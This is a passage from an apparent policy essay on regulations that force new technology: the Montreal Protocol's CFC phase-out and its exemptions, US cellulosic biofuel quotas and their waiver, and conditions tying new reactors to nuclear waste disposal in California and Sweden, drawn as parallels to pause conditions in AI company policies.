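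The companies' interests mattered as much. Carmakers had to buy catalytic converters from other companies and persuade customers to pay for them, whereas the big CFC producers could sell the replacement themselves, at a higher price and with fewer competitors. Limits on the old product could also increase their profits, because scarcity raised its price. The EPA projected that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Congress later taxed some of this windfall.

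In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1991 it encouraged the EPA to speed up the American timetable. Germany's largest producer, Hoechst, promised in 1989 to stop by 1995. Governments tended to take positions in line with those of their producers. At the London talks, the European Community wanted to end CFC use by 1997, while the United States, whose leading producer doubted that this was possible, insisted on 2000.

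The same companies resisted when regulators moved to restrict the substitutes. HCFCs still damage ozone, but producers had just built factories for them. The producers argued that an early ban would ruin the investment and slow the switch away from CFCs, and they won long deadlines.

Companies that had put off converting also got some relief. American carmakers planned to introduce air conditioners using HFC-134a in 1994, the year DuPont meant to stop making CFCs, and 140 million older cars still needed servicing. The US government had to ask DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year.

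### Trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty

After the American ban on CFC aerosols, European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays, and Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the world market. DuPont had seen this happen, and its support for the treaty depended partly on assurances that its European rivals would gain no advantage from it. AI companies raise a similar worry about pausing while their competitors continue.

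The treaty dealt with this by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that did not join. It also restricted trade in products containing the chemicals and threatened a ban on goods made using them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC-113. A country that stayed out to attract CFC factories would therefore lose many of their customers. Firms in member countries could spend money on substitutes with less fear that a rival abroad would undercut them.

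Nearly every country eventually joined. Dugoua cites economists who credit the trade measures with solving the enforcement problem and bringing in the holdouts. The measures were probably important, but developing countries also had extra time to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for conversion. It is hard to say how many would have joined under the threat of trade measures alone.

### Expert panels

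Before the treaty, regulators had no good answer to companies that said large cuts were impossible. In 1979 studies, the Rand Corporation and the National Academy of Sciences estimated that American CFC use could be cut by at most 25 and 50 percent, respectively, whatever the price.

The treaty required governments to review its limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels. The first technology panel brought together 110 experts from 22 countries, who worked in separate groups on refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons. They judged a cut feasible only if the alternative did not substantially worsen a product's performance and reliability. The *Synthesis Report* (1989) of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) summarised their conclusion that countries could cut CFCs by at least 95 percent by 2000, assuming that the HCFCs and HFCs then in testing proved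 acceptable. The head of UNEP based his proposal for a phase-out on the report's findings. Two years later the panels reported faster progress than they had predicted, with world CFC consumption 40 percent below its 1986 level (UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991)).

Most of the technology experts came from companies that used the chemicals. The organisers at first excluded experts from CFC producers, whom negotiators distrusted, but admitted them in 1990. According to *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* in Issues in Science and Technology, the user companies were willing to help show that tighter rules were feasible because they needed help meeting the 50 percent cut, which was already law. In a working group, their engineers could share solutions with competitors without breaking antitrust law. The organisers also chose members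 with overlapping expertise but different commercial interests, so that someone could spot an exaggerated claim.

The article argues for copying the system in climate policy, and its account of the panels is generous. Falkner is more wary, because companies that controlled the research could influence what everyone else thought was possible. In 1995 the panel found that ending HCFC use by 2015 was technically feasible but too expensive for owners of existing equipment, which was close to the industry's position. Even so, the panels had much better information than the EPA had in 1972, when it had to predict the performance of a General Motors car that did not exist. The article adds that assessments failed when companies believed they could block further controls, so the panels and the binding limits depended on each other.

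### Exemptions for inhalers and methyl bromide

In 1992 the treaty's members agreed on criteria for "essential use" exemptions, which let a country keep making or importing a banned chemical for a particular purpose. The country had to apply, and the technical panel checked whether a feasible alternative existed and whether recycled or stored supplies would do. The panel could not recommend most of the requests for 1996 onwards, often because someone elsewhere was already using an alternative.

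Inhalers qualified for an essential-use exemption. In 1998 the world used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make about 500 million inhalers, according to the European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998). The amounts below come from UNEP's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* and cover all essential uses of CFCs, of which inhalers were probably the largest.

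| Year | CFCs exempted (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 |
| 2000 | 8,367 |
| 2004 | 7,720 |
| 2005 | 3,321 |
| 2009 | 682 |
| 2010 | 2,488 |
| 2015 | 258 |
| 2016 | None |

The jump in 2010 coincides with developing countries' own deadline, after which their inhaler makers would have needed exemptions too. Nearly all the new inhalers use HFC-134a, the chemical developed for refrigerators. Drug companies still took about twenty years to develop affordable versions of every treatment, and a ban without exemptions would have taken medicine from people who had no alternative.

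Methyl bromide is a harder case to defend. Farmers and food companies use this gas to kill pests in soil, mills and stored food. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed that developed countries would stop using it by 2005, except for "critical uses". A use could qualify if it had no economically viable substitute, which is easier to claim than having no substitute at all. Down To Earth (2004) reported that the members exempted more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005 and then added more. For 2006 they approved over 11,700 tonnes, plus 3,000 provisionally. Each year's total was of the same order as the peak in CFC exemptions.

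The United States received the most attention. *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004), from the campaign group Pesticide Action Network, put the country's 2005 methyl bromide exemption at about 9,400 tons, or 37 percent of its 1991 use, and said it would let consumption rise in the year of the ban. The permitted uses included peppers, strawberries and dry-cured ham. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that chemical companies still did not foresee effective substitutes for every use soon.

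The exemptions expired, and users had to apply for them repeatedly. By 2025, only one developed country still had an exemption. Case-by-case exemptions kept most users under pressure to switch, whereas a general postponement would have let every user wait, including those who already had an alternative. In farming, however, the process still took two decades.

### Was this an easy case?

Many people have argued that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were already available. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. On this view, the treaty merely gave companies an excuse to sell substitutes they already had.

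That is right for sprays and mostly right for foam packaging, although the ready substitute for foam was an HCFC that later needed replacing.

The claim that companies already had substitutes is about half right for refrigeration. DuPont knew the molecule, but it had no factory and had not completed toxicity tests, and equipment makers had yet to redesign their products. The sector's use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990 before starting to fall. Dugoua found that patenting rose gradually after the treaty created a market, whereas companies hiding finished substitutes should have rushed to patent them. DuPont also dropped its work on the molecule soon after its early patents, which shows that a known molecule had little commercial value without regulation.

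The most surprising case is electronics, where the industry expected chemical companies to find a new solvent to replace CFC-113, but they didn't. In 1988 AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced that a naturally derived product could clean circuit boards, and other companies changed their manufacturing so that boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Alternatives were easier to find than the experts had thought, but electronics firms had previously had little reason to look for them.

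Governments banned halon production before anyone had a replacement for every use. They could do this because users wasted less halon in training and testing, switched to other methods where possible, and drew on existing stocks for the rest. In 1993 the panel advised that stocks were large enough to cover the uses for which countries had requested exemptions. CFC inhalers and methyl bromide were hard to phase out, and both needed years of exemptions.

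The 1987 treaty was a fairly cautious example of technology forcing. Its first target did not require a new discovery, and governments agreed to a full ban only once they had evidence that the chemicals were unnecessary for most uses.

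## American quotas for cellulosic biofuel

In 2007 the US Congress took a bigger risk than the Montreal negotiators had. It ordered oil refiners to use cellulosic biofuel, which is made from stalks, wood and grass instead of grain, although nobody was making it commercially at the time. The quota was to rise from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022.

The quota is part of the Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires a minimum amount of renewable fuel in American petrol and diesel. Refiners have met most of that requirement with ethanol from corn starch. Congress wanted cellulosic fuel because it seemed likely to be cleaner. To qualify, a fuel must produce at least 60 percent less greenhouse gas over its life cycle than the petrol or diesel it replaces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2025).

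### From stalks to fuel

Corn grain is mostly starch, which enzymes easily break down into sugar for yeast to ferment. Cellulose is also a chain of sugar molecules, but the chains pack tightly into fibres surrounded by lignin, the substance that makes wood stiff. A cellulosic ethanol plant has to open up this structure with heat, steam or acid before enzymes can reach the cellulose. The treatment can create compounds that poison the yeast, and it releases some sugars that ordinary yeast can't ferment. A few companies avoided fermentation and used heat and catalysts to turn wood into a kind of crude oil.

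In 2007 chemists could do all of this in a laboratory, but nobody had run the process cheaply and continuously on thousands of tonnes of bulky, dirty straw. The Congressional Research Service (2011) named three obstacles: the cost of conversion, getting enough plant material to the refineries, and distributing the fuel. A National Academy of Sciences study that year concluded that the industry would miss the quotas without significant advances in technology or investment, as Wallheimer (2011) reported in *U.S. unlikely to hit Renewable Fuel Standard for cellulosic biofuels*.

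Besides the quota, producers had support from the 2008 farm bill, which authorised more than $1 billion in research programmes, grants and loans, as well as a tax credit of up to $1.01 per gallon.

### Quotas and production

The table gives volumes in millions of ethanol-equivalent gallons, based on energy content. The production figures from 2013 to 2024 come from the Energy Department's Alternative Fuels Data Center, in *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels*. Other counts differ somewhat. For 2018, farmdoc daily (2019), a University of Illinois publication, gives 284 million gallons instead of 315 million. The last column is the price of a waiver credit, which refiners could buy in place of the fuel.

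| Year | 2007 law | EPA's quota | Produced | Waiver credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 | $1.56 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.0 (later rescinded) | 0 | $1.13 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.5 (struck down in court) | No figure | $0.78 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | $0.42 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 | $0.49 |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | 140 | $0.64 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 191 | $1.33 |
| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | 252 | $2.00 |
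| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 315 | $1.96 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 413 | $1.77 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 506 | $1.80 |
| 2021 | 13,500 | 560 | 568 | $2.23 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 669 | $2.31 |
| 2023 | EPA decides | 840 | 774 | None |
| 2024 | EPA decides | 1,010 (cut from 1,090) | 1,013 | $1.61 |
| 2025 | EPA decides | 1,210 (cut from 1,380) | About 1,210 | $1.91 |

In 2022, production reached about 4 percent of the volume set in the law. Even that figure overstates progress, because most of the fuel was biogas, which companies already knew how to make.

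### The automatic waiver

Congress foresaw that production might fall short. By 30 November each year, the EPA had to project the next year's production of cellulosic fuel, based on an estimate from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. If the projection was below the volume in the law, the EPA had to lower the quota to match it, whereas it had been free to refuse the carmakers' requests for a suspension.

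Refiners show they have met a quota by handing in tradable credits, one for each gallon of renewable fuel. Whenever the EPA lowers the cellulosic quota, it must also offer waiver credits. A refiner can buy enough of these to cover its shortfall for that year but can't trade or save them, according to the EPA's *Cellulosic Waiver Credits under the Renewable Fuel Standard Program*.

The law fixes their price with a formula:

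price = the larger of (0.25 × I) and (3.00 × I − G)

G is the average wholesale price of a gallon of petrol in dollars, and I adjusts for inflation since the start of 2009. EPA's *Cellulosic Waiver Credit Price Calculation for 2025* (2026) goes through the steps for 2025:

1. The agency averaged petrol prices from July 2023 to June 2024 in New York, the Gulf Coast and Los Angeles, and weighted them 37.5, 37.5 and 25 percent. This gave G = $2.56.
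2. The consumer price index had risen from 211.143 to 314.175, so I = 1.488.
3. The first option was 0.25 × 1.488 = $0.37.
4. The second was 3.00 × 1.488 = $4.46, minus $2.56, which comes to $1.91 before the intermediate figures are rounded.
5. The second option was larger, so a credit cost $1.91.

Under the formula, a gallon of petrol plus a waiver credit costs about $3 in 2009 money, unless petrol is so expensive that the 25-cent minimum applies. A refiner should be willing to pay roughly that much for a gallon of cellulosic fuel, less a discount for ethanol's lower energy content. It should also pay a premium, because cellulosic fuel counts towards a separate quota for advanced biofuels and a waiver credit doesn't. The waiver therefore gave producers a fairly stable target price, and anyone who could make the fuel for less was likely to find a buyer.

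It put very little pressure on refiners. At $1.13 a credit, the whole industry could have covered its 2011 quota for about $7 million.

### The 2013 ruling

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, sued over the 2012 quota. The EPA had projected 8.65 million gallons, or 10.45 million ethanol-equivalent gallons, while the EIA expected 6.9 million. Most of the gap came from different assumptions about new plants. The EIA assumed that a commercial plant would run at 25 percent of capacity in its first year, whereas the EPA relied on the start-up dates owners gave it.

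The EPA had also said it was weighing the uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry", and that a low figure could depress the market. Judge Williams (2013), in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, held for the D.C. Circuit that this approach was unlawful. The law required a projection, meaning a prediction of what will happen, and the EPA had to take "neutral aim at accuracy". Congress had included the waiver so that refiners would not be fined for failing to buy fuel that did not exist. The agency had predicted 5 million gallons for 2010 and 6.6 million for 2011, but none was produced in either year.

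The EPA pointed out that a refiner could carry a shortfall into the next year. The court replied that a refiner who did so in 2010 would have found nothing to buy in 2011 either.

The opinion also distinguishes the quota from the technology-forcing standards that the court had upheld, including the 1981 diesel rule. Those standards put pressure on companies with the expertise to respond, whereas the quota put it on refiners, even though the fuel producers had the expertise, the plants and the chance of profit. Williams summed up the policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers."

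The court sided with the EPA against the oil industry on some points. It held that the EPA could depart from the EIA's estimate and could use producers' own forecasts if it treated them with caution. The EPA could also leave the wider quota for advanced biofuels unchanged, because imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could fill the gap. The court saw no great technical obstacle to making those fuels. It thought output was low mainly because they lacked a market, which continued pressure would tend to fix.

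After the ruling, the cellulosic quota could not exceed the EPA's neutral forecast of how much companies would make. Any technology-forcing standard with a waiver tied to such a forecast would have the same limit. Each time companies fall short, the forecast drops and so does the next requirement, so the standard follows the technology.

Such a standard can still be useful. A company deciding whether to build a plant knows that the EPA will count its output in the next projection, so demand should grow along with supply. But nobody pays a penalty because a plant was never built. The EPA also had good reason to fear a low figure, since a quota below actual production leaves producers with surplus credits that are worth less.

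The EPA issued several later quotas after the years they covered had ended. It issued the 2014 quota in November 2015, and the quotas for 2020 and 2021 in July 2022. The close match between quota and production in those years is not evidence of good forecasting, because the agency could look up what companies had already made. It issued the 2013 quota in August of that year, then reopened it after refiners petitioned and set a final figure of 0.8 million gallons.

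### The plants that closed

The first commercial-scale cellulosic plant started up in Mississippi in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2015). Its owner, KiOR, made petrol and diesel from wood. A power failure delayed production and sent the company's share price plummeting, but KiOR was shipping fuel again by November 2013, according to the Associated Press' *Next generation of biofuels is still years away* (2013). The company filed for bankruptcy a year later.

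Abengoa, a Spanish engineering company, was building an ethanol plant in Kansas at the time. Its chief executive told the Associated Press, "We may be three years late", and added that the first aeroplane had not been profitable either. The plant opened in 2014 and stopped production at the end of 2015, when its parent company was close to insolvency. DuPont, which had replaced its CFCs, opened a plant in Iowa in 2015 and closed it two years later.

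These failures also had causes other than problems with the process. Abengoa had heavy debts from other businesses, and oil prices fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2016. The Congressional Research Service also listed uncertainty about the EPA's quotas and about tax incentives among the industry's difficulties. Still, the EIA reported that by 2017 refiners were using only about 10 million gallons of cellulosic ethanol, about half of it imported, compared with the 5.5 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel the law had called for.

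### Counting biogas

Production appears to take off in 2014 because the EPA widened its definition of cellulosic biofuel that year to include certain biogas. Bacteria in landfills digest paper, wood and garden waste and give off methane. Companies clean the gas, then compress or liquefy it for trucks and buses. Much of the methane comes from cellulose, so the classification has some scientific basis, but the bacteria do the difficult step, breaking down the cellulose, over many years at no cost.

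Almost immediately, most of the credits under the quota went to biogas. In 2014 biogas earned about 32 million credits and cellulosic ethanol earned 0.68 million, according to figures from Krueger (2015). In 2018 biogas earned 274.4 million and cellulosic ethanol 8.1 million.

Congress had hoped to avoid the environmental damage of growing crops for fuel. In the decade after the law passed, American farmers planted more corn and soybeans, partly because of the law's other quotas, according to an EPA report described in Scientific American's *How a Government Program to Get Ethanol from Plants Failed*.

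The quotas now in force are 1.36 billion gallons for 2026 and 1.43 billion for 2027 (EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026)). Biogas will supply most of this, limited mainly by the number of vehicles that can burn it, according to EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026). Some of the rest is ethanol that existing corn-ethanol plants can make from the fibre in corn kernels.

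Since 2023 the law has left the EPA to set the volumes, on the assumption that it won't need to waive them. The agency has still waived part of the quotas for 2024 and 2025, each time after the year was over. It acknowledges that retroactive changes create uncertainty. It refused to waive the 2023 quota, although production was 66 million gallons short, reasoning that it could take account of credits that refiners had saved from earlier years (EPA, 2024).

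The waiver now has organised opponents, whereas in 2010 there was hardly a cellulosic industry to object. The RNG Coalition, a biogas trade group, sued over the cut to the 2025 quota on 1 June 2026, according to Ethanol Producer Magazine's *RNG Coalition files lawsuit challenging EPA's partial waiver of 2025 cellulosic RVO*. A refiners' association had sued over the same set of rules three days earlier.

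### Why the fuel never arrived

Biogas earned the same credits as cellulosic ethanol, from the same refiners and under the same waiver. Its output grew from about 32 million gallons in 2014 to most of the billion gallons of cellulosic biofuel that companies produced in 2024. Cellulosic ethanol was still at about 8 million gallons in 2018. If the waiver or the decision to target refiners had been enough to ruin the policy, biogas should have stalled too. The best explanation for ethanol's slow growth is therefore the cost of breaking down tough plant material.

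The comparison is imperfect because a bank can judge the risk of a landfill gas project from hundreds of earlier ones but has no such record for the first ethanol plant of its kind. Quotas that changed every year, sometimes after the year had ended, therefore probably harmed ethanol companies more than landfill gas projects.

The court's point about refiners is correct but incomplete, because the two industries were not fully separate. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2011 that oil companies provided much of the private money for cellulosic research. American carmakers in the 1970s also depended on outside suppliers for their catalysts, and the emissions standard worked fairly well. But they could not legally sell a car that missed the limits, so they had a strong reason to find suppliers and test their products. A refiner without cellulosic fuel only had to pay a dollar or two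 per gallon on a tiny quota.

A law without the waiver would have given refiners more reason to invest. It would also have fined them in 2012 for not buying 500 million gallons that nobody could sell them, and Congress or the courts would probably have stepped in. Fining the fuel producers instead would have worked even less well, because a start-up, unlike a carmaker with an existing business to protect, can avoid a penalty for failing to make cellulosic fuel by never building a plant.

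## No new reactors until nuclear waste can be disposed of

In the 1970s, California barred new nuclear reactors until there was a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Sweden barred power companies from putting fuel in new reactors until they had shown how they would do this. These default outcomes were much harsher than the one under the biofuel quota, which let an oil refiner that fell short buy waiver credits and go on selling petrol. The two nuclear laws are the closest historical parallel to a pause condition in an AI company's policy, because the activity has to stop until the safeguard is ready.

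The waste is mostly spent fuel, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. Operators kept it in pools of water beside the reactor. They built the pools small because they expected to send the fuel for reprocessing, which recovers uranium and plutonium for reuse and leaves a concentrated "high-level" waste. American utilities never got that reprocessing, and about 8,000 tonnes of spent fuel had piled up by the early 1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

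Engineers had considered putting the waste in the seabed, under polar ice or in space, but the leading idea was to bury it deep in salt or rock. Burial was plausible, but nobody had demonstrated it. A repository can't be tested for thousands of years before it is used, so any proof of its safety rests partly on predictions.

The table compares the two laws with two American federal policies that dealt with the same missing technique.

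| Policy | Who had to act | Who judged | What counted as proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's moratorium, 1976 | Federal government | State Energy Commission, then the legislature | A demonstrated and federally approved method | Unmet and still in force in 2026 |
| Sweden's Stipulation Act, 1977 | Reactor owners | Swedish government | A detailed plan and evidence of suitable rock | Government accepted the plan and the reactors started |
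| US promise to collect spent fuel from 1998 | Federal Energy Department | Courts | Actual collection | Missed, with damages paid to utilities |
| US "waste confidence" findings, from 1984 | No particular body | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission's own expectation of future disposal | Licensing continued, apart from a two-year halt |

### California's moratorium

In June 1976 Californians rejected Proposition 15, which would have barred new reactors unless there was a permanent method of waste disposal. The legislature had prepared milder laws that would take effect only if the proposition failed.

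Under one of these laws, the state's Energy Commission may not certify a new nuclear plant until it finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of high-level waste exists. The responsible federal agency must also have approved the method. The law defines disposal as permanent, so better storage does not count. Related provisions cover reprocessing and the temporary storage of each plant's fuel.

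The commission must report a positive finding to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days before the moratorium can lift. Either house can reject the finding during that time. If one does and the commission repeats its finding, the legislature needs a new statute to overrule it.

The law exempted two reactors at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre, as LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* shows. Like many pollution rules, it put the burden on anyone who wanted to build new reactors.

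In January 1978 the Energy Commission decided that it could not make the finding. Two months later it rejected a request from three utilities to reconsider. Its order, which Ryan forwarded to federal regulators (*California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*, 1978), called the decision advisory and open to revision. The commission listed the federal steps it would watch for, including disposal standards, design criteria for a repository and the opening of an experimental site called the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. It expected most of them within a few years. The pilot plant opened in New Mexico in 1999, but it takes waste from nuclear weapons work, not spent fuel from power stations.

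### The 1983 Supreme Court ruling

Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978. Under federal law, only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may regulate the safety of reactors, while states decide whether a power plant is needed and makes economic sense. The utilities argued that California was regulating safety. They won at trial but lost on appeal, and in April 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium. *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that the decision surprised many observers.

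California won by arguing that its law was about money. It said that without permanent disposal, storage pools might fill up and force reactors to close, and nobody could estimate what a plant's waste would eventually cost. The utilities replied that the law never mentioned cost, and that it grew out of Proposition 15, which had openly aimed to protect people and land. The court declined to search for the legislators' real motives, but said that federal law would have overridden a state moratorium based on safety.

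The economic argument limited what the condition could require. Proposition 15 would have had California judge whether a disposal method was safe, but the law that survived left that judgment to the federal government. An appeals court wrote, in a passage the U.S. Supreme Court quoted, that California was concerned "not with the adequacy of the method, but rather with its existence". The state could therefore hold up construction for decades over waste but could not require the eventual disposal method to be adequate.

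The law probably blocked fewer plants than its age suggests. The trial court found that the law made further nuclear investment "an unreasonable risk" and that the utilities would revive their plans without it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Court upholds state A-plant bans* reported that seven other states also barred new reactors. But for about three decades after 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors in any state, mainly because of high costs and slower growth in demand for electricity.

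The moratorium applied regardless of how safe a reactor was. In 1988, a San Diego company was promoting a gas-cooled design that its supporters thought would be easier to license. The Los Angeles Times' *PUC Chief Puts Gas-Cooled Reactors on the Back Burner* reports that the head of California's utilities regulator said the state would still allow no new plants without a permanent solution for waste.

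### Fifty years without a finding

Neither the Energy Commission nor the NRC has ever found the condition met, according to *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications. The Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* (2025) reported that opponents of the moratorium have tried to repeal or amend it since 2008.

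The latest attempt began in February 2026 with a bill to allow reactor technologies that the federal government had licensed since 2005, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). By May its backers had reduced it to a study (ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026)). The governor signed that version on 30 September. It gives the Energy Commission until 1 January 2028 to assess new nuclear plants and recommend changes to state law, including to the moratorium, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026). The moratorium stays in force until the legislature acts on such a recommendation.

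Legislators reopened the question even though no one had solved the waste problem. Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, found them much less worried about spent fuel than in the past and more worried about meeting the state's target of carbon-free electricity by 2045. If they lift the moratorium, it will probably be because they no longer want to require a way to dispose of the waste before allowing new reactors.

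Each side in the debate has part of the history right. The Breakthrough Institute's *Clarifying the Record on AB 2647* argues that plants can store waste safely on site until a repository opens, and that the moratorium does nothing about disposal. Haakon Williams of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, which defends the moratorium, says that after fifty years "we remain no closer to a responsible solution" (Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*). The law kept new plants from adding to the waste. But only the federal government could provide a repository, and it lost nothing when a California utility couldn't build, so the law put no pressure on it to provide one.

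### The federal promise to collect waste from 1998

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress gave the Energy Department the job of building a repository. Utilities signed contracts to pay a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, and in return the department promised to start taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998.

In 1987 Congress narrowed the search to one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, but two years later a new administration tried to withdraw the application, and Congress stopped funding the project. Nguyen (2026), in *Levin unveils strategy to relocate spent fuel at San Onofre nuclear plant*, attributes the halt to opposition from state officials and residents. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications also lists technical and legal challenges, poor management, weak quality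 control and rising costs. The scientific principles for burying waste in rock were already known, but the project also needed a site where residents and politicians would accept it, or where Congress was willing to overrule them for decades.

When the 1998 date arrived, the department had nowhere to put the fuel. Utilities sued for the cost of storing it themselves, and the courts held that the government had broken its contracts. By 2024 the government had paid the utilities more than $10 billion.

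These damages do little to speed up work on a repository. The money comes from a general Treasury fund for court judgments, not from the Energy Department's budget. The utilities recover much of their extra storage cost and can keep their reactors running. Taxpayers bear the loss, and few of them know about it.

San Onofre closed permanently in 2013, but more than 1,600 tons of its spent fuel sit about 100 feet from the Pacific, according to the *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station 2026 Report* (Office of Representative Mike Levin, 2026). Levin, whose district includes the site, reports $100 million in federal money in 2026 for managing such fuel and finding places willing to store it. *San Onofre's nuclear waste is stored on the beach* (LAist, 2026) reports that he now proposes sending the plant's fuel to one of several possible sites for storage and processing. Moving it to another temporary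 site would help the coast but would not satisfy the moratorium, which requires permanent disposal.

### Waste confidence

In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sought a nationwide rule like California's. It asked the NRC to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that high-level waste could be disposed of permanently. The NRC refused, citing progress towards a repository and the storage available in the meantime. One appeals court upheld the refusal, but in 1979 another told the commission to examine whether its optimism had a sound basis.

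The NRC opened a formal proceeding, which became known as the waste confidence rulemaking. California's Energy Commission took part with officials from New York, Illinois and other states (State Group (1981)). In 1984 the NRC announced that it had "reasonable assurance" that safe disposal was technically feasible and that a repository would be available by 2007–09. It also concluded that plants could store their fuel safely until then.

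In 1990 the NRC changed its forecast date for a repository to 2025. In 2010, as the Yucca Mountain project was collapsing, it replaced the date with a statement that a repository would be available "when necessary", so the forecast could no longer turn out to be late.

In 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck down the 2010 version, partly because the NRC had not considered what would happen if nobody ever built a repository. The commission suspended final licensing decisions for about two years while it studied the question. In 2014 it issued a new rule based on an analysis that included storing the fuel indefinitely, on the assumption that people would replace the containers about once a century. Licensing then resumed without a repository, because the court had required a better account of the risk and the NRC had supplied one.

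The NRC's forecasts of a repository were badly wrong, but its claim that plants could store fuel safely in the meantime has held up well. In 1982 a congressional research office warned that some reactors might have to shut by the mid-1990s for lack of storage space. Utilities avoided this by packing fuel more tightly in their pools and moving older fuel into dry steel and concrete casks. This success weakens California's economic argument, which rested on the danger of sudden closures. But it also made a permanent solution less urgent, and temporary storage that works this well can easily become permanent.

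### Sweden's Stipulation Act

Sweden gave the task to the companies that wanted to run the reactors. In 1976 the Centre Party, which opposed nuclear power, formed a government with two parties that supported it. According to the Swedish anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, the Centre Party had to let one completed reactor start up, and in return it could choose the energy minister. It then wrote the Stipulation Act, which Parliament passed in April 1977. Six reactors were already running and more were on the way.

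The Act covered reactors whose owners had not applied for final approval by October 1976. To get permission to load fuel, an owner could choose either of two routes, set out in KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979):

- sign an adequate reprocessing agreement, and demonstrate "how and where" the waste from reprocessing could go into "absolutely safe" final storage; or
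- demonstrate the same for spent fuel that nobody had reprocessed.

No engineer can show that a repository will be absolutely safe for thousands of years. The notes accompanying the bill set a more practical standard, under which officials needed enough detail to evaluate safety, including the form of the waste, the design of the store and the means of transport.

In December 1976, before the vote on the bill, Sweden's four nuclear utilities responded to it by setting up a joint project called KBS, a Swedish abbreviation for "nuclear fuel safety". KBS published its first plan on 7 December 1977, within eight months of the law, and a second in June 1978. It had an outline to work from, because a government commission had already recommended in 1976 that the country reprocess its fuel and bury the remaining waste in bedrock. Its owners also had a strong reason to work quickly, since they could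 not use their nearly finished reactors.

The first plan worked as follows:

1. A foreign plant would reprocess the fuel and melt the high-level waste into glass inside steel cylinders. Thirteen reactors running for 30 years would produce about 9,000 of them.
2. Sweden would store the cylinders for about 30 years, while the heat they gave off fell by roughly half.
3. Workers using remote controls would enclose each cylinder in 10 centimetres of lead and 6 millimetres of titanium.
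4. The canisters would go into holes in the floor of tunnels 500 metres down, in rock that let little water through.
5. A mixture of sand and clay would fill the holes, and eventually the tunnels and shafts.

The layers were meant to back each other up. KBS assumed the canister would last only 1,000 years, though it thought the likely figure was much higher. Groundwater would then reach the glass, but at the rate measured in tests, flowing water would take 3,000 years to dissolve one millimetre of it.

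### The dispute over the rock

The utilities used the first plan to apply for permission to fuel two reactors. On 5 October 1978 the government refused, saying nobody had shown that a large enough body of suitable rock existed. It otherwise accepted KBS's methods and conclusions.

KBS had drilled to about 500 metres in three areas. It stressed that it was only trying to meet the law's requirement to show "where" safe storage was possible, not looking for a site to propose for a real repository. The utilities thus took the requirement to be about whether Sweden had the right kind of rock. A stricter reading would have required a place they intended to use.

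The coalition fell, and after more drilling a minority government approved the first plan. *Model or Muddle*, a chapter on Swedish waste policy that is critical of the industry, argues that the decision was political. It says the safety case depended on rock without cracks, and that the drilling found no such rock. Supporters of approval pointed to a part of the Sternö site in southern Sweden that had no known cracks, but nobody had drilled there. Critics called the holes that had been drilled the "political boreholes".

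KBS's summary required only that the rock have low permeability, a weaker condition than having no cracks, so the two sides may have been applying different tests. An area without boreholes is still poor evidence under either test.

Enforcing the law was also politically damaging. *Nuclear politics in Sweden* links the conflict over nuclear power to the fall of two governments. The ministers who judged the plan had to either accept doubtful evidence or leave expensive new reactors idle, and the coalition that refused permission did not last.

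### Does a plan count as a safeguard?

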